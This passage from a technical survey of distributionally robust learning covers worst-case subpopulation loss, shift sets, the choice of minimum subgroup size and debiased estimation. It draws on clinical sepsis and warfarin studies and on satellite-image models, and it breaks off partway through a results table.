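| Old, untested | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Young, tested | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Young, untested | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

At α = 0.5, an adversary free to reweight both variables takes all the old patients and no young ones, for an error rate of 24%. If the age distribution is fixed, the adversary must take half of each age group. It takes all the tested patients and fills the rest of each half with untested ones, which gives error rates of 28% among the old and 9% among the young, or 18.5% overall. The cut-offs are η = 0.20 for old patients and 0.05 for young ones. The testing rate doubles from 30% to 60% while the age distribution stays the same,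 so 18.5% is the relevant error rate for the question about testing policy.

Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same contrast in a real diagnostic model. At a share of 0.6, the worst covariate shift changed the age distribution substantially, while the worst change in test ordering did not change it.

Several of the sets above are special cases. If S is empty, W = X gives the marginal set, W = X₁ gives the set for part of the input, and W = (X, Y) gives the joint set. Setting S = X and W = Y reverses the covariate-shift restriction, so the distribution of inputs stays fixed and labels given inputs may change. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) also varies the labels given inputs, but only over mixtures of the relations it estimates for latent groups. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026)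 applies the constraint during training. Its adversarial weights on examples sum to one within each environment, so they can move weight between examples in the same environment but not between environments.

### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied their set to models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency department encounters over four years at one hospital, Hospital A, with 17 features drawn from vital signs, lab tests and demographics. Sepsis occurred in 2.1% of encounters. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation. They treated test orders as mutable, and demographics and disease status as immutable.

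A change in test-ordering policy is not a covariate shift here. The label is among the immutable variables and the test order is an input, so the change alters what an order implies about disease. An order is a strong sign of sepsis if doctors test mainly patients who look septic, but it is no sign of sepsis if they test everybody.

To check the method, they used a second hospital in the same health network, Hospital B, with similar patients but a test-ordering rate of 23% instead of 11%. As the share shrank, the ordering rate in the worst-case group at Hospital A rose, and it reached 23% at a share of 0.39. The model's accuracy at Hospital B should therefore be no lower than the estimated worst case at that share. It turned out to be lower than at Hospital A and close to the estimate, well within the 95% confidence interval. (Their estimator includes a correction for errors in the fitted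 μ and η, which they call debiasing, though Li and colleagues dispute that it achieves this.)

The result is encouraging, but it is a single comparison. Setting the share at 0.39 required knowing Hospital B's ordering rate, which a developer would not have for an unknown future site. The theory gives a bound and does not predict a close match, so another hospital with the same ordering rate might have done much better than the bound. Accuracy is also a weak measure for a rare disease, since a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right on 97.9% of encounters. It would be just as accurate in every worst-case group, because disease status is immutable.

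The method also helped compare models. A second model, trained to be stable under changes in test ordering, beat the ordinary one by a margin that grew as the share shrank and was significant at shares of 0.1 or less. The ordinary model significantly outperformed qSOFA, a simple and commonly used warning score, on all of its own worst-case groups. The smaller the worst-case group, the less test orders correlated with sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely rather than selectively, although even doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes later work by some of the team and US Food and Drug Administration staff on finding patient subgroups on which a model may underperform.

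The declining correlation can also imply an unrealistic testing policy. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, simulate a clinic where half of the patients are sick and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The distribution of disease status is held fixed. If the adversary has to keep less than 27% of each group, it can select only healthy patients who were tested and only sick patients who were not. The worst case is then a clinic that tests every healthy patient and no sick patient, which no hospital would do. The conditional set allows this because it keeps the patient population realistic but does not require a realistic testing policy.

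A shift in W given the immutable variables S represents a real change of policy only if S contains enough variables to account for confounding between W and whatever W affects. Thams and colleagues give an example in which an analyst holds only disease status fixed and treats age as dependent on disease and test orders. Reweighting the test orders then changes the age distribution, even though ordering tests does not affect anyone's age.

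### Categories that the user names

Hu and colleagues restrict the adversary to a fixed list of groups. Each example belongs to a category z, and only the proportions of the categories may change:

q(x, y | z) = p(x, y | z), while q(z) may differ from p(z)

They call the categories latent, but the user has to assign every training example to one, perhaps by class, by subclass, or by the time and place of collection. The reasoning behind the last option is that data collected in the same circumstances are likely to become more or less common together. The set is a core-attribute set with one discrete attribute, except that an f-divergence ball of radius δ replaces the cap of 1/α:

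Σ_z p(z) f(w(z)) ≤ δ and Σ_z p(z) w(z) = 1

Let R_z be a model's error rate in category z and R its average error rate. Because the weights average to one, the reweighted error is R + Σ_z p(z)(w(z) − 1)(R_z − R). With f(t) = (t − 1)², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum, and the adversary reaches the bound by making w(z) − 1 proportional to R_z − R. This gives

worst-case error = R + √δ · √( Σ_z p(z)(R_z − R)² )

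provided that δ is small enough for no weight to become negative. The first term is the ordinary error rate. The second, which Hu and colleagues call sensitivity, is √δ times the standard deviation of the error rate across categories.

At δ = 0.5, the lender's original classifier ranked ahead of the replacement under the joint ball, although the original is worse for type B borrowers. With the two types as categories, the formula gives a worst case of 32.2% for the original and 29.9% for the replacement, so the replacement ranks first.

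Hu and colleagues trained their linear classifiers with ERM, with joint DRO, and against the structured set. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence with δ = 0.5 and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The table gives a selection of the test errors, in per cent. "Worst-case" means the worst case over the structured set.

| Dataset and categories | Average error, ERM | Average error, structured | Worst-case error, ERM | Worst-case error, joint DRO | Worst-case error, structured |
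|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, classes | 15.3 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| blood, classes | 22.4 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| phishing, classes | 6.1 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| satimage, classes | 25.2 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter, subclasses | 17.5 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |

On the adult dataset, joint DRO did no better than ERM. Structured training cut worst-case error by more than 11 points and raised average error by 3.4. Its worst-case error is barely above its average error, so the classifier must be wrong about equally often on both classes. Across all 12 comparisons with ERM, structured training had a lower worst-case error in 11 and a higher average error in 11. Average error sometimes rose sharply, nearly doubling on the letter dataset.

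These figures come from test data reweighted using the same categories, divergence and δ as in training. They show that structured training protects against the shift the user specified, but not whether real populations shift that way. In the rows where the categories are classes, the shift is also not a covariate shift. If defaulters become more common while the distribution of files within each class stays the same, the probability of default for a given file goes up.

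Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers Under Prior Shifts*, centre the ball on proportions that the user considers likely, instead of those in the training data. Without retraining the model, they multiply its predicted probability for each class by g/π, where π is the class's share of the training data and g is a weight learned on held-out data. One model can therefore serve several robustness requirements. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses how changes in the proportions of K fixed groups affect large pretrained models of tabular data. It finds that the effect on a model's loss depends on the size of the change, how much the groups' losses differ, and whether the change favours groups with high or low losses.

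All of these methods protect only the listed categories. The adversary cannot change a badly served subgroup's share of its category, so protecting hidden subpopulations requires a richer Z.

### Shifts with parameters, and shifts that move examples

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out that a ball around the training distribution limits the size of a shift without modelling how the shift arises. Thams and colleagues model the mechanism instead. The user picks which conditional distributions may change and a formula for the change, and the adversary picks the formula's parameters within a bound. In the simulated clinic, the formula could add the same number to the log-odds of a test for every patient. Adding 1 raises the testing rate from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones, so doctors still test the sick more often. Several distributions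 can shift at once, and the distribution of labels given inputs may change. In a trial on synthetic images of faces, the adversary controlled 31 parameters for how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick occurred in people of each sex and age group. The worst small shifts it found lowered a gender classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. However, the user must have recorded the attributes, and the method does not directly cover changes in how images with the same attributes look. Thams and colleagues also warn that the worst case will be too optimistic if the chosen formula misses an important real change.

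Anchor regression, a related approach for linear models, lets the adversary intervene on chosen "anchor" variables while the equations linking the other variables stay fixed. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) combines it with CVaR. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) uses a matrix to bound the size and direction of the permitted shifts, so the set of permitted shifts shrinks as the user learns more about which shifts are likely.

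Transport sets let the adversary move examples instead of reweighting them. Moving an example from one point to another has a cost, and the average cost must stay within a budget. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, protect labels by making it infinitely expensive to change one:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = c_x(x, x′) + ∞ · 1{y ≠ y′}

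The adversary can then change the pixels in a picture of a cat but not the label. The same method can keep any part of the input fixed, such as everything in an image outside a small region.

Duchi and colleagues describe transport sets as another way to consider shifts in the input distribution. In these sets, the adversary moves an example's input but keeps its label, so the overall proportions of the labels cannot change, while the distribution of labels at a given input can. For example, moving a defaulter's file until it matches that of a borrower who repaid raises the default rate among borrowers with that file. A marginal set instead lets the adversary raise the overall default rate by giving risky files more weight, but the rate for each file stays fixed. The transport assumption suits changes too small to affect the correct label, such as slight noise in an image.

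Other transport sets adjust the restriction. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) defines a ball for shifts in discrete covariates only. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) replaces the infinite cost with a parameter that weights label changes relative to feature changes. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets separate limits on changes in inputs and changes in the input–label relation. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, argue that when some variables cause others, an unrefined transport set contains unrealistic distributions, which makes models too conservative. They admit only distributions that obey the same causal equations as the original, with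 different noise.

Transport sets and interventions on anchor variables can cover inputs that nobody has observed, but reweighting cannot, because it multiplies existing probabilities by weights and so leaves a zero probability at zero. This limit applies to core-attribute sets, the conditional-shift set, sets built from named categories, and the parametric sets of Thams and colleagues. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of events that occur in an intensive care unit but never in an emergency department. Reweighting emergency department records cannot show how a model will handle those events.

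## Choosing the minimum subgroup size

In the five-input example, the worst-case subpopulation loss at α = 0.25 was 0.248. Any group that makes up at least a quarter of the population and has the same P(y | x) as the rest of the population therefore has an expected loss of at most 0.248, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it.

Most such groups have losses well below this bound. A group reaches 0.248 only if it contains everyone with input x₄ or x₅ and no one with x₁ or x₂. In a region where 15% of residents have x₅, 15% x₄, 15% x₃, 25% x₂ and 30% x₁, high-risk inputs are clearly more common than in the whole population, but the expected loss is only 0.14. Several non-overlapping groups also cannot all have losses close to the bound. Two such groups, each a quarter of the population, together make up half of it, and the worst half has a loss of 0.172, so their losses average at most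 0.172.

Li and colleagues concede that the guarantee can be too conservative when the core attributes have a natural geometry. If Z is a home address, for example, the adversary can form its group from scattered houses, even though real communities occupy connected areas.

Groups smaller than α get a weaker guarantee. For a nonnegative loss, the worst fraction a of the population cannot contribute more total loss than the worst fraction α that contains it, so

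worst-case loss at a ≤ (α/a) × worst-case loss at α, for a < α

A group half as large as the chosen minimum can therefore have at most twice the worst-case loss.

### What a small α costs

With 10,000 examples and α = 0.05, the tail average rests on about 500 of them. At α = 0.01 it rests on about 100. For a known conditional risk μ, Li and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated worst-case loss is at most

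(Cσ/α) · √(log(2/δ)/n)

where σ measures how widely μ varies and C is a constant. Halving α doubles this bound, and it takes four times as many examples to bring it back down. In practice analysts also have to estimate μ. The average error of that estimate enters the bound multiplied by 2/α, because all of the error might fall in the tail.

These are upper bounds, and the typical error grows more slowly as α shrinks. Under Li and colleagues' large-sample variance formula, the standard error grows roughly as 1/√α if the spread of losses within the tail stays the same. Lowering α from 0.20 to 0.05 then roughly doubles the standard error, while the bound quadruples. Li and colleagues advise choosing α based on domain knowledge and the size of the dataset relative to the complexity of Z.

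### Policy floors and proxy groups

A regulator or a company can sometimes set the minimum subgroup size directly. For example, Li and colleagues describe requiring good performance for every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the collected data. This minimum, α, is a share of the data rather than of the people the model will serve. Li and colleagues also mention cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute, in which fewer than 5% of participants were non-white. In data like these, a 20% minimum would leave out non-white patients even if they were all counted as one group.

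Another way is to find a recorded group about as large as the hidden ones. For a medical model that should work for patients of every race aged 50 or over, Li and colleagues set α to the share of the least represented race in that age range. The guarantee then covers every group of that size, including groups not defined by race or age.

*Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on protecting groups that are unlabelled in the training data, gives the same reason for matching α to a group: the worst-case loss bounds the loss of the worst hidden group when α is close to the smallest group's share. In practice it treats α as a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer tunes. Duchi and colleagues also list α among their hyperparameters and use values from 0.1 to 0.4 in different experiments. Tuning α requires a separate measure, such as the loss on a few labelled groups, because the worst-case loss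 never rises as α increases, so minimising it over α would always lead to α = 1.

Recent work on rare shifts does not give a general rule either. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* uses data from recorded environments, such as hospitals or days. Its method penalises the squared mean prediction error of each environment, averaged over the worst α fraction of environments, and a second parameter, γ, scales the size of the shifts covered. Once α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the method covers every shift in the training data if γ is at least 1, and lowering α further changes nothing. This gives a natural lower limit for α, but one can find it only because the environments are recorded.

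The same paper also shows that a small α is not worth using if the shifts follow an elliptical distribution, such as a normal one. Lowering α then has the same effect on the ideal model as raising γ, but makes the estimates more variable. A small α helps when rare shifts point in a different direction from common ones. In one example, a tenth of the data comes from environments with a large shift in a different direction. Ordinary anchor regression, which corresponds to α = 1, needs γ of at least 10 to cover these environments, whereas α = 0.1 covers them with γ = 1. The paper also compares α = 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on New York taxi fare data, with 261 pickup zones as environments.

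### The whole curve, and the certificate α*

A modeller who cannot justify any single α can plot the worst-case loss against α. The table gives this loss for two models on the five-input population. The original model has conditional risks of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40 at x₁ to x₅, and the alternative has 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.24.

| Minimum share α | Worst-case loss, original | Worst-case loss, alternative |
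|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.121 |
| 0.50 | 0.172 | 0.143 |
| 0.35 | 0.211 | 0.161 |
| 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.192 |
| 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.224 |

The original model is better on average, but the curves cross at α = 0.81. The alternative is better for protecting groups smaller than that, so anyone with that goal can choose it without settling on an exact α.

It is often easier to say how much loss is tolerable than how small a group deserves protection. Let ℓ̄ be the highest acceptable loss. Li and colleagues define the certificate of robustness as the smallest share at which the worst case is still acceptable:

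α* = inf { α : worst-case subpopulation loss at α ≤ ℓ̄ }

If α* is small, even small groups have acceptable losses, but if it is large, the model may fail a group that makes up much of the population.

Suppose ℓ̄ = 0.20. The original model's curve crosses this level between α = 0.35 and α = 0.50. In that range the adversary takes all of x₃, x₄ and x₅ and fills the rest of the group from x₂, which gives a loss of 0.08 + 0.046/α. Setting this equal to 0.20 gives α* = 0.38. The same calculation gives α* = 0.16 for the alternative, which therefore protects much smaller groups.

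Using the certificate means choosing ℓ̄ instead of α, and the ranking of models can depend on ℓ̄ too. With ℓ̄ = 0.12, the original model has α* = 0.875, while the alternative has no certificate because even its average loss exceeds 0.12.

Analysts must estimate the curve from data, and errors in the curve carry over to α*. If the original model's worst-case loss is off by 0.01, the α* for ℓ̄ = 0.20 moves to 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the sign of the error. The same error moves α* more where the curve is flatter. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the relative error of the estimated α*, but the bound widens for very small shares, so they state it with a floor that the analyst picks. With high probability, either the estimate is close to the true α*, or the true α* is below the floor and the model is at least as robust as the floor requires.

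### The warfarin study

Li and colleagues also computed the curve for models that predict warfarin doses. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors often find it by trial and error. Earlier research had found that linear regression predicts the dose better on average than several more complicated methods. Li and colleagues asked whether such a simple model also predicts well for the patients it serves worst.

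The data covered 4,788 patients. The models predicted the square root of the dose, and the loss was the squared error. Li and colleagues compared linear regression, ridge regression (which adds a penalty on large coefficients), and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forests and XGBoost). They let the adversary reweight all the recorded features. The proxy group, the least represented race among patients aged 50 or over, made up 5% of the data, or about 240 patients.

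Linear regression closely matched the other three models over a range of α, including 5%. The exact α hardly mattered for choosing between these models, so Li and colleagues concluded that the simplest one was a sound choice.

At small α, such as 5%, all four models did much worse, with worst-case losses up to six times the average. Because the loss is a squared error, this corresponds to root-mean-square errors about 2.4 times as large. Normally distributed noise with the same variance for every patient would by itself raise the joint worst case to 5.6 times the average at α = 0.05, but it would not raise the marginal worst case. The sixfold increase therefore suggests real differences between patients, provided the estimate of μ is sound.

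### When α is wrong

Developers rarely know what share of the population the group that needs protection makes up. If α is set below that share, the guarantee still covers the group, but the model may lose accuracy by protecting groups that do not exist. If α is set above it, only the weaker bound for groups smaller than α applies.

Duchi and colleagues tested the second kind of error in their toy regression problem, where the noiseless minority makes up 15% of the population. They trained with α = 0.3, twice the true share, and measured the worst-case loss at many other group sizes. For comparison, they used an oracle, a model that minimises the larger of the two groups' losses and so requires knowing the groups. The loss of marginal DRO stayed within 1.2 times the oracle's at every size, while ERM and joint DRO had substantially higher losses in the tail. However, the setting was favourable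 because they tuned another parameter of marginal DRO on 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 labels each, which few real datasets could provide.

In another simulation, they trained with α = 0.15 and tested on the worst 5%, comparing three approximations to the marginal worst case. Two capped the adversary's weights at 1/α, as the definition requires, and the third used a softer limit. One of the capped versions did about as well as the soft one when the training and test sizes matched, but only the soft version gave reasonable results when they differed. The 1.2 figure also came from the soft version, so it is evidence for the softer limit and not for marginal DRO in general.

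### Softer limits on size

The original set requires the density ratio L to be at most 1/α at every input. A softer rule limits only an average of its powers. For some q > 1, it requires

(E[L(X)^q])^(1/q) ≤ 1/α

L can then exceed 1/α at some inputs if they are rare enough. The distributions that satisfy this rule form a ball in the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

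D_q(Q‖P_X) = log E[L(X)^q] / (q − 1)

The radius of the ball is p·log(1/α), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The worst-case loss over the ball is

min over η of { (E[(μ(X) − η)₊^p])^(1/p) / α + η }

When p = 1, this is the CVaR formula. A larger p gives more influence to inputs whose risk is far above η. The p-th root of an average p-th power is at least the plain average, so the result is an upper bound on the CVaR at the same α. Duchi and colleagues build their training method on this bound.

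A short calculation shows how much further the soft limit reaches. Suppose that L never exceeds 1/a. Since L averages to one, E[L^q] is at most (1/a)^(q−1), and the soft rule holds whenever a ≥ α^p. The ball therefore contains every subpopulation with a share of at least α^p. With p = 2, setting α to 0.3 covers all groups down to 9%, and setting it to 0.15 covers all groups down to 2.25%. These figures are below the 15% minority in the first simulation and the 5% test group in the second, which helps explain why the soft version tolerated the wrong α. (The match is not exact, because the training method only approximates the bound.)

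The extra coverage makes the bound more pessimistic. For the original model in the five-input example, the soft worst case with α = 0.5 and p = 2 is 0.281, compared with a CVaR of 0.172 at a share of 50% and 0.248 at 25%, the smallest share that the ball fully covers.

The soft limit is also harder to explain to people outside the field. Duchi and Namkoong interpret divergence balls as drawing the subpopulation size at random and then taking the worst group of at least that size, but they call it "challenging" to connect a ball's radius precisely to a size.

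Li and colleagues propose making the mixture of sizes explicit. The modeller assigns weights to several values of α and averages the corresponding worst-case losses. In the simplest case, a weight t goes to one chosen α and the rest to α = 1:

t × (worst-case loss at α) + (1 − t) × (average loss)

With t = 0.5 and α = 0.25, the original model scores 0.179. In this version, the adversary cannot give any input zero weight, because every input has a density ratio of at least 1 − t.

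A more cautious modeller can specify a collection of such weightings and take the worst of them. Li and colleagues use a known theorem from finance to show that, if the population can be divided into arbitrarily small parts, any worst case over reweightings that depends only on the distribution of μ equals the worst case over some collection of weightings of α. The soft limit above corresponds to a collection that includes arbitrarily small groups. A modeller who chooses a divergence ball therefore also implicitly chooses subgroup sizes.

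## Estimating the worst-case loss of a given model

An auditor with a finished model and a fresh labelled dataset can compute the loss on every example, but the worst-case subpopulation loss depends on the conditional risk μ, which the auditor has to estimate first.

### Several labels for each input

The direct way is to collect several independent labels for each input and average the loss over them. Duchi and colleagues analyse this for n inputs with m labels each. The averages go into the CVaR formula in place of μ:

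min over η of { (1/(αn)) Σᵢ ( (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢⱼ) − η )₊ + η }

If the losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of this estimate is at most

(CM/α) · √((1 + log(1/δ)) / min(m, n))

where C is a constant. The bound is of order n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2), so extra inputs cannot make up for having few labels per input. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the bound is smallest for 100 inputs with 100 labels each.

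Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate, because it treats an estimated μ as if it were exact. Noise in the estimated μ pushes the result up. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 28% at every input, so that the true worst case is 28% at every α. With α = 0.2 and a very large number of inputs, the plug-in gives:

| Labels per input | Estimated worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 48% |
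| 100 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 30% |

With one label per input, the plug-in estimate equals the joint worst case. With 10 labels, about 12% of the inputs have five or more errors by chance, and these inputs make up more than half of the tail. With m labels per input, the overestimate shrinks like 1/√m, and it falls below one percentage point only at about 4,000 labels.

A constant error rate is an unfavourable case for the plug-in estimate, because any input can fall in the tail by chance. If the error rates were instead spread evenly between 10% and 50%, chance would matter mainly for inputs near the cut-off, and the plug-in estimate with 100 labels per input would be about 1.5 points too high, rather than 6.

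Replicate labels are feasible when people do the labelling, since several annotators can label the same photograph, but impossible when the outcome happens only once, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Duchi and colleagues therefore describe the method as a gold standard that is hard to achieve in practice.

### Borrowing from similar inputs

Without replicates, the auditor has to pool information across examples with similar core attributes Z. Li and colleagues do this in the following steps, using data that played no part in training the model:

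1. Split the data into K equal folds and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, fit a regression μ̂ that predicts the loss from Z by minimising the squared error. Any machine learning method will do.
3. Find q̂, the (1 − α)-quantile of the predictions. This step needs only values of Z, so cheap unlabelled records can help.
4. On the fold set aside, compute the CVaR of the predictions.
5. Add a correction, which is the average over that fold of L̂(Zᵢ) · (ℓᵢ − μ̂(Zᵢ)). Here ℓᵢ is the observed loss, and L̂ is 1/α where the prediction is at least q̂ and 0 elsewhere.
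6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the K results.

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 · σ̂/√n, where σ̂² is the variance of (μ̂ − q̂)₊/α plus the variance of the correction term.

Stopping at step 4 would give a plug-in estimate. Step 5 corrects it by comparing the predictions with the observed losses in the group the regression flagged. Suppose α = 0.2 and the regression predicts an average error of 35% in its worst fifth, but the model's error rate on those examples in the held-out fold is 31%. The correction is then −4 points, which lowers the estimate to 31%. Whenever the flagged group makes up exactly a share α of the held-out fold, the predictions cancel and the estimate equals the group's average observed loss, so the regression affects the estimate only by choosing the group.

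This removes the upward bias in the example above. If the error rate is 28% everywhere, any group that the regression flags by mistake will have an error rate of about 28% on new data, even with one label per input.

No group with a share of α can have an expected loss above the worst case, so if the regression flags the wrong group, the corrected estimate is too low on average. Underestimating the loss is the dangerous error in an audit. The plug-in estimate can err in either direction, because overfitted predictions are too spread out and raise it, while over-smoothed predictions lower it.

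### Why a slow regression is good enough

Flexible regression methods usually converge more slowly than the n^(−1/2) rate of a simple average. If the predictions are off by at most ε at every value of Z, the plug-in estimate can be off by as much as ε when the errors in the tail all have the same sign.

Regression errors affect the corrected estimate only if they put examples on the wrong side of the cut-off. Errors of at most ε move the quantile by at most ε, so this can happen only where the true risk is within 2ε of the true cut-off. Swapping such an example for another near the cut-off changes the loss by an amount proportional to ε. If μ has a bounded density there, the share of such examples is also proportional to ε, so the total error is proportional to ε². With 10,000 examples and ε = n^(−1/3), ε is about 0.046 and ε² is about 0.002, which is small compared with a sampling error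 of order n^(−1/2) = 0.01.

Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is normally distributed around the true value in large samples, with an error of order n^(−1/2), provided the regression converges slightly faster than n^(−1/3). The argument about squares suggests that n^(−1/4) might be enough, but the stricter rate compensates for a cruder bound on the misplaced examples. Subbaswamy and colleagues use lemmas from Jeong and Namkoong's *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) in the proof for their own estimator, to bound the misplaced share by order n^(−1/6). Multiplying this by a regression error of n^(−1/3) gives n^(−1/2).

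The condition applies to the largest error at any value of Z, not the average error. This is demanding because a regression can be accurate on average and still be far off where data are sparse, and a group on which the model performs poorly may well be there.

### Ties at the cut-off

The theorem also assumes that μ(Z) has a positive density at its (1 − α)-quantile. The assumption fails if Z takes only a few values. In the five-input example, with α = 0.25, the cut-off falls at x₃, which makes up 15% of the population, but only a third of that share belongs in the worst quarter.

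Suppose the regression is right everywhere except at x₃, where it predicts 0.14 instead of 0.12. The true worst case is 0.248, and the plug-in estimate is 0.252. The correction puts the full weight of 4 on all of x₃, so it subtracts 0.15 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.012. The result is 0.240, which is twice as far from the true value as the plug-in estimate.

Subbaswamy and colleagues solve this by adding a tiny random number to each prediction, which breaks the ties. About a third of the x₃ examples then fall above the cut-off, the correction shrinks to −0.004, and the estimate returns to 0.248. Random numbers between 0 and u change the quantity being estimated by at most u, which was 0.00001 in the sepsis study.

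### Bounds for finite samples

The normal approximation holds only in large samples. Li and colleagues also prove two bounds for a dataset of any size, for losses between 0 and B. With high probability, the first bounds the error in each fold by

(CB/α) · ( √r + √(K log(2/δ)/n) ) + (2/α) · a

Here a is the root-mean-square distance between μ and the best regression function in the chosen class, and r measures the complexity of the class relative to the amount of data. A richer class lowers a but raises r. For a class with VC dimension V, a standard measure of flexibility, r is roughly V · log(n/V)/n. With 10,000 examples, √r is about 0.08 for V = 10 and 0.48 for V = 1,000. Dividing by α = 0.2 gives 0.4 and 2.4 before any constants. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless for large neural networks.

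The second bound replaces complexity with performance on held-out data:

(2/α) · ( √[Δ(μ̂) − Δ(μ̄)]₊ + a + CB · (2K log(2/δ)/n)^(1/4) )

Δ is the mean squared error in predicting the held-out losses, and μ̄ is the best function in the class. A huge network can do well if it predicts new losses nearly as accurately as μ̄. The tradeoff is that the last term shrinks only like n^(−1/4).

Δ(μ̄) is unknown, so Li and colleagues suggest replacing it with the smallest held-out error that any function in the class can achieve. But if the network is flexible enough to fit the held-out losses perfectly, this minimum is zero, and the square root then includes all the label noise. For a constant error rate of 28%, the noise alone is √(0.28 × 0.72) = 0.45, so the bound at α = 0.2 is at least 4.5.

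Both bounds grow in proportion to the regression error rather than its square, so neither shows the advantage of the correction. That advantage appears only in the large-sample theorem, which also gives the confidence interval.

Li and colleagues checked convergence in a simulation with five normally distributed inputs. The labels followed a linear rule, which was reversed for the 5% of examples with the highest values of the first input. With that input as Z and α = 0.3, the estimates approached the true value of 0.647 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000. The test was easy because Z had one dimension. The plotted quantity also appears to be the plug-in estimate, in which case the simulation does not test the correction.

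### Does the cut-off need its own correction?

Subbaswamy and colleagues published a corrected estimator in 2021. Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimator in their conference paper that year. They later added a correction, and in the expanded paper they argue that the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues is not actually debiased.

For a set with a single cut-off, that estimator is the average over the held-out fold of

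(μ̂ − η̂)₊/α + η̂ + 1{μ̂ ≥ η̂} · (ℓ − μ̂)/α

where 1{μ̂ ≥ η̂} is 1 if the prediction reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues use almost the same formula, but they choose η to minimise the first two terms on the held-out fold, whereas Subbaswamy and colleagues take η̂ from the other folds. According to Li and colleagues, this makes η̂ a second estimated ingredient that needs a correction of its own. They also object that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, a rule for differentiating the minimum of a function, although the formula contains no minimum.

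We can test the main claim with a short calculation. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) gives the standard condition, Neyman orthogonality. It requires the derivative of the formula's expected value with respect to each estimated ingredient to be zero at that ingredient's true value. Small errors in the ingredients then have no first-order effect on the expected value.

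For η, set μ̂ to the true μ. The last term averages to zero whatever η is, because at each value of Z the losses average to μ. What remains is E[(μ − η)₊]/α + η, whose derivative is

1 − P(μ ≥ η)/α

When η is the (1 − α)-quantile of μ, μ is at least η for exactly a share α of the population, so the derivative with respect to η is zero. A small increase in the predictions μ for the flagged group raises the first term and lowers the last term by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to μ is also zero.

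For example, let μ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with α = 0.2. The correct cut-off is 0.8 and the worst-case loss is 0.9. A cut-off of 0.75 or 0.85 gives 0.906, and a cut-off of 0.775 or 0.825 gives 0.9016. Halving the error in the cut-off divides the error in the estimated loss by four. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) also estimates a quantile function in a related problem, and the error of its orthogonalised formula is likewise quadratic in the quantile error.

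The two estimators are nearly identical. With the same regression and flagged group, Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimate is higher by exactly the amount by which the objective at η̂ exceeds its minimum on the held-out fold. This difference is second-order, and both papers derive the same large-sample variance.

So the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues is debiased to first order, as long as there are no ties at the cut-off. Li and colleagues are right that Danskin's theorem does not apply directly to the formula, but ordinary differentiation gives the result without it. They also mention "important errors" in the proof. Checking the derivative at the true values does not rule out errors elsewhere, such as in the bounds on the second-order terms. These bounds matter more for shifts in a conditional distribution, as in the sepsis study, where η(s) has to be accurate at every s.

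### Choosing between satellite-image models

Li and colleagues also tested whether the estimate helps to choose a model for future data. They used images taken up to 2013 to compare four models that sort satellite images into 62 categories of land use, then checked the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the models started from networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection. Two of those were DenseNets, one trained with ERM and the other with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises features whose best classifier differs between domains. The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

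| Model | Accuracy, past | Average loss, past | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–18 | Average loss in Africa, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
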